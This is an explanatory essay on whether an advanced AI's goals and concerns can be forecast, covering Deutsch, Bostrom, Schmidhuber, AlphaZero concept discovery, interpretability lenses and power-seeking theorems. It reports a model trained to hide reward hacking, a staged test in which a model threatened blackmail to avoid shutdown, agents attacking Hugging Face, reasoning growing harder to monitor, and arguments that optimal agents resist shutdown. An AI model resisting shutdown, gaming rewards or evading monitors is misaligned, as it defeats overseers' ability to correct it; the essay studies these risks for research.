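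According to Deutsch, thinkers create explanations by making guesses and criticising them. They have no fixed test for whether an explanation is true, or even probably true, so they also have to improve their criteria. Objectives are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and revises them in the same way. To fix an AGI's objective, a programmer would have to stop it from considering some ideas, which would damage its ability to think. Deutsch adds that without running an AGI, nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think.

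David Deutsch uses chess to contrast AI with AGI. Programmers have improved chess engines by narrowing their search to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it might decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he calls AI and AGI almost opposites, because an AI must do what its program requires, while creative people are fundamentally disobedient.

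An AGI's goals might be partly predictable even if Deutsch is right that it could revise any of them. He himself predicts that an AGI that grew up free in a society of mostly decent people would not generally become an enemy of civilisation. In an earlier essay quoted by Gizmodo, he compares programming a running AGI to education and debate, "moral as well as factual". Parents can often guess roughly what values their child will have as an adult, even though they cannot prove what the child will never think. But such guesses rely on long experience with children, and nobody has comparable experience with AGIs.

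A fixed objective also seems compatible with creativity. AlphaGo's only objective was to win at the board game Go, yet it beat the best human players with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. Deutsch could reply that Go has fixed rules, whereas an AGI must deal with problems that nobody has defined. As evidence for his broader claim, he argues that prehistoric societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. But a society that punishes all novelty is not much like a mind that has one final goal and welcomes any new way of reaching it.

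A mind can be creative about its methods without changing its final goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of using horses to pull a vehicle so that he can drive to the supermarket, buy food and stay alive. He could replace the horses with an engine, walk instead of driving, grow his own vegetables, or run his body on electricity. Deciding that he would rather starve would not be a creative solution. He grants that people sometimes change their deepest values, as when they came to reject slavery, but argues that they can regard such a change as progress only if they have some criterion by which the new values are better.

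Deutsch could accept that every change needs a criterion and still deny that any one criterion survives all the changes. Suppose the mathematics system starts by valuing truth, generality and brevity. It gives up brevity because its shortest proofs often hid errors. It begins to value explanation because it can generalise theorems more easily when it understands why they hold. Later it gives up generality because its most general theorems explain the least. Each change was an improvement by a standard the system held at the time, but truth is the only one of its three original values left.

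A system with a single, definite final goal would have reason to refuse changes to that goal, as Bostrom argues. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a creative mind would have one goal that ranks everything else, or several standards, each of which it can use to criticise the others. People seem closer to the second, but this does not show that every creative mind must be.

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, contrasts the views of followers of two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think that learning about the world can show an agent how to satisfy its desires but should not change them. According to the essay, Kantians think some things are worth wanting, so the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. A commenter objects that Kant's principle is purely formal and does not direct anyone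 towards a particular end.

Even if the goals of rational minds did converge, people could predict them only if they knew what the goals would converge on. In the essay's scenario, superintelligences discover a cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. If such a discovery is possible, people cannot know in advance what it would be, for the reason Popper gave.

### Curiosity as learning to compress

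A mind's curiosity might follow a rule even if its goals do not. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008) proposes such a rule. An observer stores everything it has experienced and tries to compress the record, using regularities to store it in fewer bits. For example, someone who knows the law of gravity can record the fall of many apples without listing every position of each one.

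In Schmidhuber's theory, data are interesting while the observer is learning to compress them better. If L(t) is the number of bits the observer needs on day t to store a particular record, a simple version of his measure is

interest on day t = L(t − 1) − L(t)

Consider three records, each 1,000 bits long. The first is all zeros, and the second lists the results of 1,000 coin tosses. The third starts with a block of 100 random bits, followed by the same block with every 0 and 1 swapped, and these two blocks alternate until the end. On day 1, the observer sees no pattern in the third record. On day 2, it notices that the record repeats every 200 bits, and on day 3 that the second block is the first one swapped. Ignoring the few bits needed to state these rules, the observer needs this many bits:

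| Record | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Interest on days 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hidden pattern | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 800, 100, 0 |

Schmidhuber compares the zeros to sitting in a dark room and the coin tosses to watching random noise on a screen. Both are dull, because the observer already knows everything about the zeros and can never learn to predict the coin tosses. An agent that sought only surprises would watch the noise forever, but one that sought compression progress would soon get bored. The hidden pattern would interest the second agent for two days and then become as dull as the zeros.

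Schmidhuber suggests building this kind of curiosity into artificial agents as an additional reward. It would guide an agent when no other reward was available or the agent didn't know how to get more. The mathematics system would be in this position during its free week. If it had such curiosity, it would skip conjectures it could prove at once, drop those on which it was making no progress, and work where it expected to learn the most for its effort.

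Nobody knows whether a trained system would develop such curiosity without a special reward. Schmidhuber argues that sufficiently general learning methods would discover it wherever it helped them, and that building it in would mainly save computation. The evidence from current models is mixed. Claude Mythos Preview prefers difficult and novel tasks, as the theory predicts, but it also has long, circular conversations with copies of itself, where an agent that wanted to keep learning would have changed the subject.

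### Novel and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) analyse creativity from the point of view of someone observing what a system produces, such as a series of research papers. They call the system open-ended if its products remain both novel and learnable to that observer.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

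- **Novelty:** for every t and every later product T, there is a still later product T′ for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier products always makes a given later one easier to predict.

In a simple case, an observer who has read t papers predicts paper T with an error of T − t. After 10 papers, the error is 10 for paper 20 and 20 for paper 30, so the papers are novel. After 19 papers, the error for paper 20 has fallen to 1, so they are also learnable.

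A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned the probabilities, no later picture is harder to predict than the others. If someone keeps switching it to new and unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier kinds do not help the observer predict the next one.

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, an engineering student could learn a lot, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. Similarly, expert Go players can learn from programs whose play is too strange for an average player to learn from.

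Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended. If they are right, an engineer who stopped watching the mathematics system today would find its later work harder and harder to predict. An engineer who kept watching would predict it better, but only while they could still understand and remember what the system produced. A system can also be its own observer. With a better memory than people have, it could go on finding its work novel and learnable after its engineers could no longer follow it. Deutsch, however, believes that people could in principle understand anything an AGI thought.

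Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players because it kept discovering new ways to beat them, even though its goal never changed. To support his argument, Deutsch would have to show that general intelligence differs from AlphaGo in this respect.

### Why the subject remains open

Neither theory predicts what a creative mind would find interesting. In Schmidhuber's theory, this depends on what the observer already knows and how it learns. Two systems with the same curiosity would be drawn to different problems if one had studied number theory and the other geometry, and each would move on once it stopped learning. In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the observer's interests determine how to measure the error ℓ. A research student would try to predict a paper's method and ignore its font, while a typographer might do the opposite. To apply the definition with the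 mathematics system as the observer, the engineers would already have to know what it cared about.

The theories do make some subjects unlikely. Bostrom's imaginary machine might count grains of sand forever because that was its final goal, but a system that was merely curious would stop once counting taught it nothing new. A curious system might still neglect what people consider important. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems. It could also miss simple ideas. Researchers have beaten reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, with strategies that even amateurs could learn.

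Some novelists have imagined what superhuman minds would think about. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a computer built for military strategy loses interest in war and lectures people about evolution and human reason. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs called Minds amuse themselves by simulating universes with different physical laws. In both cases, the minds turn to richer subjects when their ordinary work no longer occupies them, which is broadly consistent with the theories of curiosity. But Lem and Banks could choose only subjects that a human could think of.

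Current AI systems provide little evidence about what an advanced AI would choose to study, because people usually choose for them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. A discovery made this way shows what a system can find when someone else chooses the problem. Studies that let the model choose, such as Szeider's, have been short.

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the language models of the time were not open-ended because they were trained on fixed datasets, so someone who could model all of that data would eventually find nothing new in the models' output. They acknowledged that retraining on new data might change this, and named reinforcement learning as one possible route to open-endedness. Their conclusion may therefore not apply to the mathematics system, which also learns from millions of its own attempted proofs.

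The engineers could test Schmidhuber's theory during the free week. They could offer the system open problems from 20 areas of mathematics, without any reward, and measure how quickly it improved in each area. If it spent most of its time where it improved fastest, they could use its learning curves to forecast its interests over the next few weeks, though not its interest in a subject that did not exist yet.

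## Whether its concerns could lie beyond human concepts

Even if nobody can forecast what the mathematics system will discover, its engineers might understand the discovery once they saw it. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators, but people could see afterwards that it was strong and original.

Popper's argument about future knowledge applies only to prediction. A much stronger claim is that an advanced AI could have goals or preoccupations that nobody could explain to any human, even after the AI had acted on them. If so, they might be missing from every list of possibilities that people could write.

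An AI's methods could be impossible for people to understand even if its goal were as simple as cooling a house. The stronger claim is that people might not understand the goal itself.

### Minds that stop at nine

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things humans could never conceive of. He imagined a species whose adults all have the minds of human nine-year-olds. They could think and talk about many things, but could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of them suspected that some truths lay beyond the whole species, it would be right, even if no cleverer species existed to confirm it. Nagel thought humans could be in the same position.

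The philosopher Colin McGinn called this condition cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. A rat's mind is closed to things a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind to things a person can grasp. McGinn believed human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, although a differently built mind might find the explanation ordinary.

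These examples make closure plausible, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first kind of mind on Earth without such limits. They do not prove it, because Nagel stipulated that his imaginary species could never learn more, and whether humans have such a limit is the point in dispute.

Someone who cannot understand a theory may also still understand the goal of a person who studies it. One of Nagel's nine-year-olds could not follow general relativity but could understand that a physicist wanted to know why things fall. From that crude description, the nine-year-old could predict fairly well which lectures the physicist would attend. Similarly, a person blind from birth doesn't know what red looks like but can learn that a painter loves red and guess which tube of paint will run out first. People might therefore be able to predict some effects of an AI's concern without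 fully understanding the concern.

### Humans in the service of ants

Nobody can give a direct example of something humans could never think of, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants had managed to make humans serve them, and writes short fictional memoirs by humans who serve the ants in different ways.

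In one memoir, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens an ant colony. They end up covering much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release anteaters next to colonies and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

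In other memoirs, a fungus is killing the ants. Some humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They manage to communicate where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease. Other humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a very different creature.

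Most of these memoirs describe methods that an ant could not understand. But the humans who fight the fungus want to keep the ants alive, and an ant that could understand anything would presumably understand that goal. Even the owners of the anteater farms want dead anteaters, a goal the ants could partly describe. The comparison is stronger for real human concerns, such as composing symphonies or proving theorems, which have no counterpart in an ant's life.

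Unlike ants, people can ask what an unfamiliar word means, and can use words such as "quark" to refer to things they hardly understand. Conitzer accepts that the analogy with ants is imperfect, and considers the possibility that a superintelligence would be only moderately far ahead of people. It might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as well as people could after several generations of joint work. With a lot of effort and help, people could still contribute usefully to its decisions.

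He doubts this picture because it requires that nothing significant lies beyond what humans can learn. As evidence, he notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions, and they teach thousands of students to do the same. A forecaster who understood an AI's goals as well as physicists understand electrons would be very well placed to make predictions about the AI.

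### Recognising a mind that nobody can translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. To treat someone's noises as speech, an observer has to suppose that some of them are true statements about the speaker's surroundings. If the speaker makes a particular noise whenever it rains, for example, it may mean "it is raining", and an observer who notices this has already begun to translate. If no noise matches anything the observer can describe, the observer has no reason to regard the noises as a language. Davidson also argued that an interpreter must assume the speaker is right about most things, because otherwise the interpreter could never tell a strange belief from a bad translation.

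Suppose the mathematics system repeatedly fills 50 pages with symbols that nobody can read, then proves in ordinary notation a theorem it had previously failed to prove. Suppose also that it fails whenever the engineers delete the pages. The engineers would have good evidence that the symbols express mathematical thought, even though they could not translate a single line. Davidson could reply that they have started translating, since they know which theorem the pages concern. That seems fair, but they might never manage to translate more than that.

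Davidson thought partial failures of translation were not clear evidence of different concepts, because an interpreter could always attribute them to different beliefs instead. Nagel argued against this view with the example of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could translate much of what other adults say but would never understand the rest, and it would be odd to describe their failure to understand Gödel's theorem as a disagreement.

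Davidson's argument makes it unlikely that people would ever knowingly face a mind whose every concern was alien. It also fits present AI systems, which learn from human writing and can discuss most human subjects. A more realistic possibility is a mostly familiar mind with a few concerns that people cannot understand.

### Longer than a lifetime

David Deutsch, who thinks a creative mind can revise any of its goals, denies that an AI could have concerns people would be unable to understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the same steps. On this view, an AI's advantage would be in speed and memory,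 which people could make up for with machines of their own.

This argument assumes, without enough support, that anyone who can carry out a computation can also understand it. A clerk who worked through the mathematics system's calculations by hand would arrive at its next lemma without knowing why the system chose it. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a program, which a universal brain can run. But most of the clerk's program would be on paper, and philosophers have disagreed since John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 about whether a person in that position understands anything.

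Deutsch's view has better support from history. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but have since produced set theory and quantum physics, so human understanding extends far beyond what our ancestors needed. It may still have a limit, though, and we might be unable to distinguish a subject humans can't understand from one in which progress is slow.

Even if Deutsch is right, an explanation could take longer than a human life. Suppose that understanding some concept requires ten simpler concepts, that each of those requires ten others, and so on for seven levels, with no overlap. A student would have to learn about 11 million concepts. At one a minute for eight hours a day, this would take about 63 years. With eight levels, it would take about 630 years.

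Real subjects overlap heavily, and a good teacher finds shortcuts, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly the time can grow. People also divide such work. The first proof that mathematicians had found every finite simple group (a basic type of symmetry) filled more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors, and probably no single person has checked every line. But each author understood what they were all trying to prove. If understanding an AI system's goal itself required the long chain of concepts, a hundred specialists could each understand part of it without any of them being able to say what the goal was.

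If the system's goal would take 630 years to explain, engineers who must decide this year whether to run it are little better off than if humans could never understand the goal. But they could try to reduce that time by looking for a summary, building better teaching tools, or asking the system for a rougher description and testing whether it predicts the system's behaviour.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

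People have tried to learn concepts from a superhuman system in at least one domain, chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the system for chess ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

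The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero had concepts humans lack. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent dimensions the network's activity covered. In one of the late layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 dimensions and the human games 7,857. The extra 5 per cent suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not, though the number of dimensions is only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

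To find a particular concept, the researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it considered and rejected. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at some point in the chosen line, and z⁻ the list for the same point in the rejected line. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as little total weight as possible, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every point in the two lines.

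The product v · z is the sum of the numbers in z, each multiplied by its weight in v. The vector v therefore picks out something more strongly present in the lines AlphaZero prefers, and nobody has to name it in advance.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and others that applied to only one position. The researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves could learn to find them from examples. Requiring that this earlier version not already know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because they did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

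Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Then they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any names or explanations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
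| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Schut and colleagues report gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, although the fourth player's counts work out to a gain of 9. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and worsened for 2.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought the bishop back to a square it could have reached at once. The detour seemed to waste time, but the advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, and White could later give up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth 6. A grandmaster given the puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the final square. The same player later learned something useful about the concept, improving from none out of four to two out of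 four on its puzzles, even though the researchers warned that their written description of it might not capture its full depth.

The evidence that people can learn such concepts is encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

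The study could not have found an unteachable concept, because the researchers kept only concepts that another system could learn quickly. Nobody tried to teach people the discarded concepts, though most of those may have been familiar or useless. Chess also gave the grandmasters advantages that people might lack when trying to understand an AI's concerns. The grandmasters already shared AlphaZero's goal of winning, all the new concepts were ways of reaching it, and they could check an idea by playing it out on a board. If the mathematics system cared about something people had never thought of, the engineers would have no agreed standard, like checkmate, for telling whether they had understood it.

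### Whether capable systems come to share concepts

An advanced AI's concepts would be less likely to be alien if all capable minds came to describe the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are already moving towards a shared description. They found that as vision and language models grew larger, the two kinds became more alike in which things they represented as similar.

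To measure this, researchers can give a vision model many pictures and a language model the captions of those pictures. Each model turns each item into a list of numbers, which serves as a point in space. For each picture, the researchers find the ten nearest other pictures, and for its caption, the ten nearest other captions. The overlap between the two sets shows how similar the models are in which items they place close together. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points.

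*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can appear to agree more for reasons unrelated to the world. Measures that compare how two models arrange a whole set of data tend to rise when a model uses more numbers to represent each item, even if the data are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so models with more layers have more chances to match by luck.

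They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recording how high the score rose when pictures and captions no longer belonged together. If s is the real score, τ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

The correction turns a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 into 0.125. The researchers applied it to 204 pairs of models and 1,024 pictures with captions. On a standard measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When agreement was measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, but find little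 evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement, or even on the distances between neighbours.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that wider convergence remains possible, because the correction can itself remove the trend in the overall arrangement when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures in this debate differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

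People can predict an AI's concerns only if the description of reality that networks share includes human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a test of this. If brains and networks are approaching the same picture of reality, the factors that make networks resemble each other, such as size and skill, should also make them resemble human brains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the brain, but reports no consensus on what they are converging towards.

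Language models might resemble people simply because they learn from human text. AlphaZero is more informative because it learned chess without human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports accurately recovering many human chess concepts from its network's activity. The rules of chess seem to lead very different learners to many of the same ideas. Together with the extra dimensions in AlphaZero's games, this suggests that AlphaZero shares many concepts with humans and has a smaller number that humans had not reached.

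Similar arrangements can have different meanings, just as a railway plan and a wiring diagram could have exactly the same shape. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that the hypothesis lacks a standard for deciding what a network's internal states are about. The paper recommends studying how a system uses those states in its tasks.

Liu and colleagues, who used models' internal activity to forecast how training would affect their values, also compared the models with one another. For each of eight combinations of model and training method, they measured how similar the internal patterns were for each pair of 66 values, and checked whether the combinations ranked the pairs in the same order. The average correlation between combinations was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.75. If the patterns for honesty and fairness are similar in one model, they are probably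 similar in another.

This agreement is striking, but all four base models came from two families, Olmo and Qwen, and presumably learned from much of the same text. The 66 values also came from a document written by people, so the method could not have revealed a value that humans have no name for. Agreement about how values relate to each other also doesn't show which values a model will pursue, just as two people can agree completely about how ambition and kindness differ and still want different things.

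### Reading a network's unspoken words

If developers could read an AI's thoughts directly, they might notice an unfamiliar concern before it affected anything. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. They warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

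In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for reading some of a model's unspoken thoughts, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Let h be the activity at one of these layers, and h_final the activity from which the model chooses its next words. The researchers measure how a small change in h would affect h_final, then average over 1,000 texts and over the present and later words:

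J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies h, the model's internal activity, by J and converts the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The scores show which words that activity makes the model more likely to say at some point. These words often appear neither in the text the model is reading nor in its answer.

Experiments show that the model uses this activity to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8", and "spider" was among the unspoken words. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". When they removed the most active patterns of this kind throughout, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

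The lens can also reveal a goal. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens just as the model began to answer. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a similar model without the hidden goal.

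This is the most promising kind of evidence so far for the mathematics engineers, because it could distinguish between goals that lead to the same proofs. They could see whether words about the checker come up when the system starts a proof. They would still have to interpret the result, since a system that pursued truth might also think about the checker. The researchers in the experiment knew which goal to look for, and it had an English name.

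Such readings can also correct forecasts based on behaviour. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but its unspoken words included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who saw only the original behaviour would have been too confident about how the model would act in a situation it believed was real.

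The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary, a limit that matters especially for alien concerns. If the mathematics system had a concept that no human word expresses, the lens might list a few loosely related words or show nothing recognisable. The method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero does not need a word for each concept, but it produces unnamed patterns that researchers then have to interpret.

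The words also cover only a small part of the network's activity. Anthropic estimates that this verbal workspace accounts for under 10 per cent of it and holds at most a few dozen concepts at once. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was processing a Spanish passage. The model then said the language was French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A habit that training had made automatic, including the pursuit of a goal, might similarly affect behaviour without appearing among the words.

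### When written reasoning becomes harder to follow

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an easier way to follow their thoughts. People or other AI systems can read this text for signs of an unexpected aim. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct much of what they were trying to do.

This source of evidence may be getting worse. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This is a serious problem for forecasting, but it does not show that Astra has concepts that people lack. A mathematician's private notes can be unreadable to colleagues who would understand every idea in them. A model's reasoning can likewise become hard to follow because the model leaves out steps, does more of its reasoning internally, or writes in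 a way that does not match what it is doing.

Training could push the mathematics system in this direction. If its reward depends only on the finished proof, it has no incentive to make its working notes readable to humans. It might compress a page of algebra into one invented symbol, then use that symbol to define another. After a million proofs, the notes could look unreadable to humans even if a good student could learn the concept behind every symbol.

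The engineers could ask the system, or train another model, to translate the notes into ordinary mathematics. A fluent translation could still be wrong, so they would need to test it. They could give some mathematicians the translation and others only the theorem, and ask both groups to predict which lemma the system would try next. If the group with the translation predicted no better, the engineers would know that the translation had missed something important, but not whether better teaching could convey it.

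## Which goals can be foreseen without knowing the particular mind

Auditing training data, reading a network's activity and testing a translation of its notes all require a system to examine, so a forecaster can't use them on an AI that nobody has built yet. Bostrom's three grounds for prediction could still help: successful design, inheritance from a human, and instrumental reasons that most final goals share.

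### What each ground requires

A forecaster who predicts a system's goal from its designers' intentions has to know who will build it, what they will want, and whether they can make it pursue that goal stably. The designers of the mathematics system say openly that they want true theorems, so only their skill is in doubt. The experiments on proxy goals show that this doubt is serious, though better training methods could reduce it.

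An AI's goals might be predictable if it inherits them from a human. Suppose a laboratory digitally copied the brain of a mathematician who loved number theory. The copy would love it too only if this motive survived both the copying and whatever later made the copy more intelligent. Bostrom warns that goals could be corrupted at either stage. A model trained on human text inherits motives only in a looser sense.

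Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because the same means can serve many different ends. Forecasts based on this claim hold only if the system has a final goal, notices which means would serve it, and judges that the benefits of those means outweigh their drawbacks. Bostrom argues that such forecasts become more useful as intelligence increases, because a more capable agent is less likely to overlook a useful means.

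### Means that serve almost any end

Omohundro's basic drives include survival, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources, as well as the preservation of goals. Bostrom's list is similar, with a separate entry for better technology. He also describes when each of these instrumental goals would lose its value:

| Instrumental goal | Why it serves most final goals | When an agent might not pursue it |
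|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal will do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will then pursue what it wants now | Others would trust it more if it changed them |
| Better reasoning and more information | Better decisions | Expert advice is available, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | More results from the same materials | It would never use the technology |
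| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Rivals already hold them, or it cannot use them cheaply |

Bostrom avoids the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return serves many human goals, since it prevents trouble, but people don't have a drive to do it. The mathematics system could avoid being switched off because it still had a theorem to prove, without fearing being switched off.

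The expectation that an AI will seek more intelligence can have important exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. An AI with a settled task and a reliable adviser might likewise have little use for more intelligence.

An agent with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. An agent that cared only about its home planet could also want material from elsewhere to build defences or calculate how to use the planet better. Both examples assume that resources are easy to obtain, which Bostrom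 expects only once technology is far more advanced.

### Counting goals in a small decision tree

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal agent acts to collect the most reward. They ask which actions are optimal under most reward functions.

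Suppose the mathematics system has finished a proof and can take one of two actions:

- **Stop:** this leads to one end state, in which it is off.
- **Continue:** this leads to a further choice among three end states, in which it works permanently on algebra, geometry or number theory.

Suppose a system can end up either switched off or doing one of three kinds of work, and its goal is a ranking of these four end states. There are 24 possible rankings. Being off ranks highest in 6 of them, and one of the three kinds of work ranks highest in the other 18. Continuing is therefore optimal for three quarters of these goals, even though none of them includes survival as an aim. If continuing could lead to 99 end states instead of three, it would be optimal for 99 per cent.

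Turner and colleagues count in the same way, by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. A goal of being off, for example, gives that state a score of 1 and the others 0. Moving the 1 among the four states produces four goals, and continuing is optimal for three of them. Their general theorem covers much larger environments, but it guarantees only that the option with more end states is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the other option. In the game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

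They also define the power an agent has in a state s, as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, including R(s). The average is over reward functions. A reward that comes one step later is worth γ times as much, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. If each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one random score. For a patient agent, the power of being able to choose among the three kinds of work is close to 3/4, the average of the highest of three random scores.

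More power does not always make an action better. Suppose the system can go straight to a junction that leads to two end states, or to a waiting room where it can either stay forever or go on to the junction. The waiting room gives a patient agent more power than the junction does (3/4 versus 2/3), because it leaves three endings open instead of two. But going there is a detour unless the system wants to stay, so the direct route is optimal for two thirds of random goals. Turner and colleagues use a case like this to show that it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power.

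### What the count assumes

The result about shutdown assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next moment would compare two scores, one for being off and one for being on. Swapping those scores would reverse its choice, so across the possible arrangements it prefers each action equally often. The forecast that a system will avoid shutdown therefore depends heavily on how far ahead it plans.

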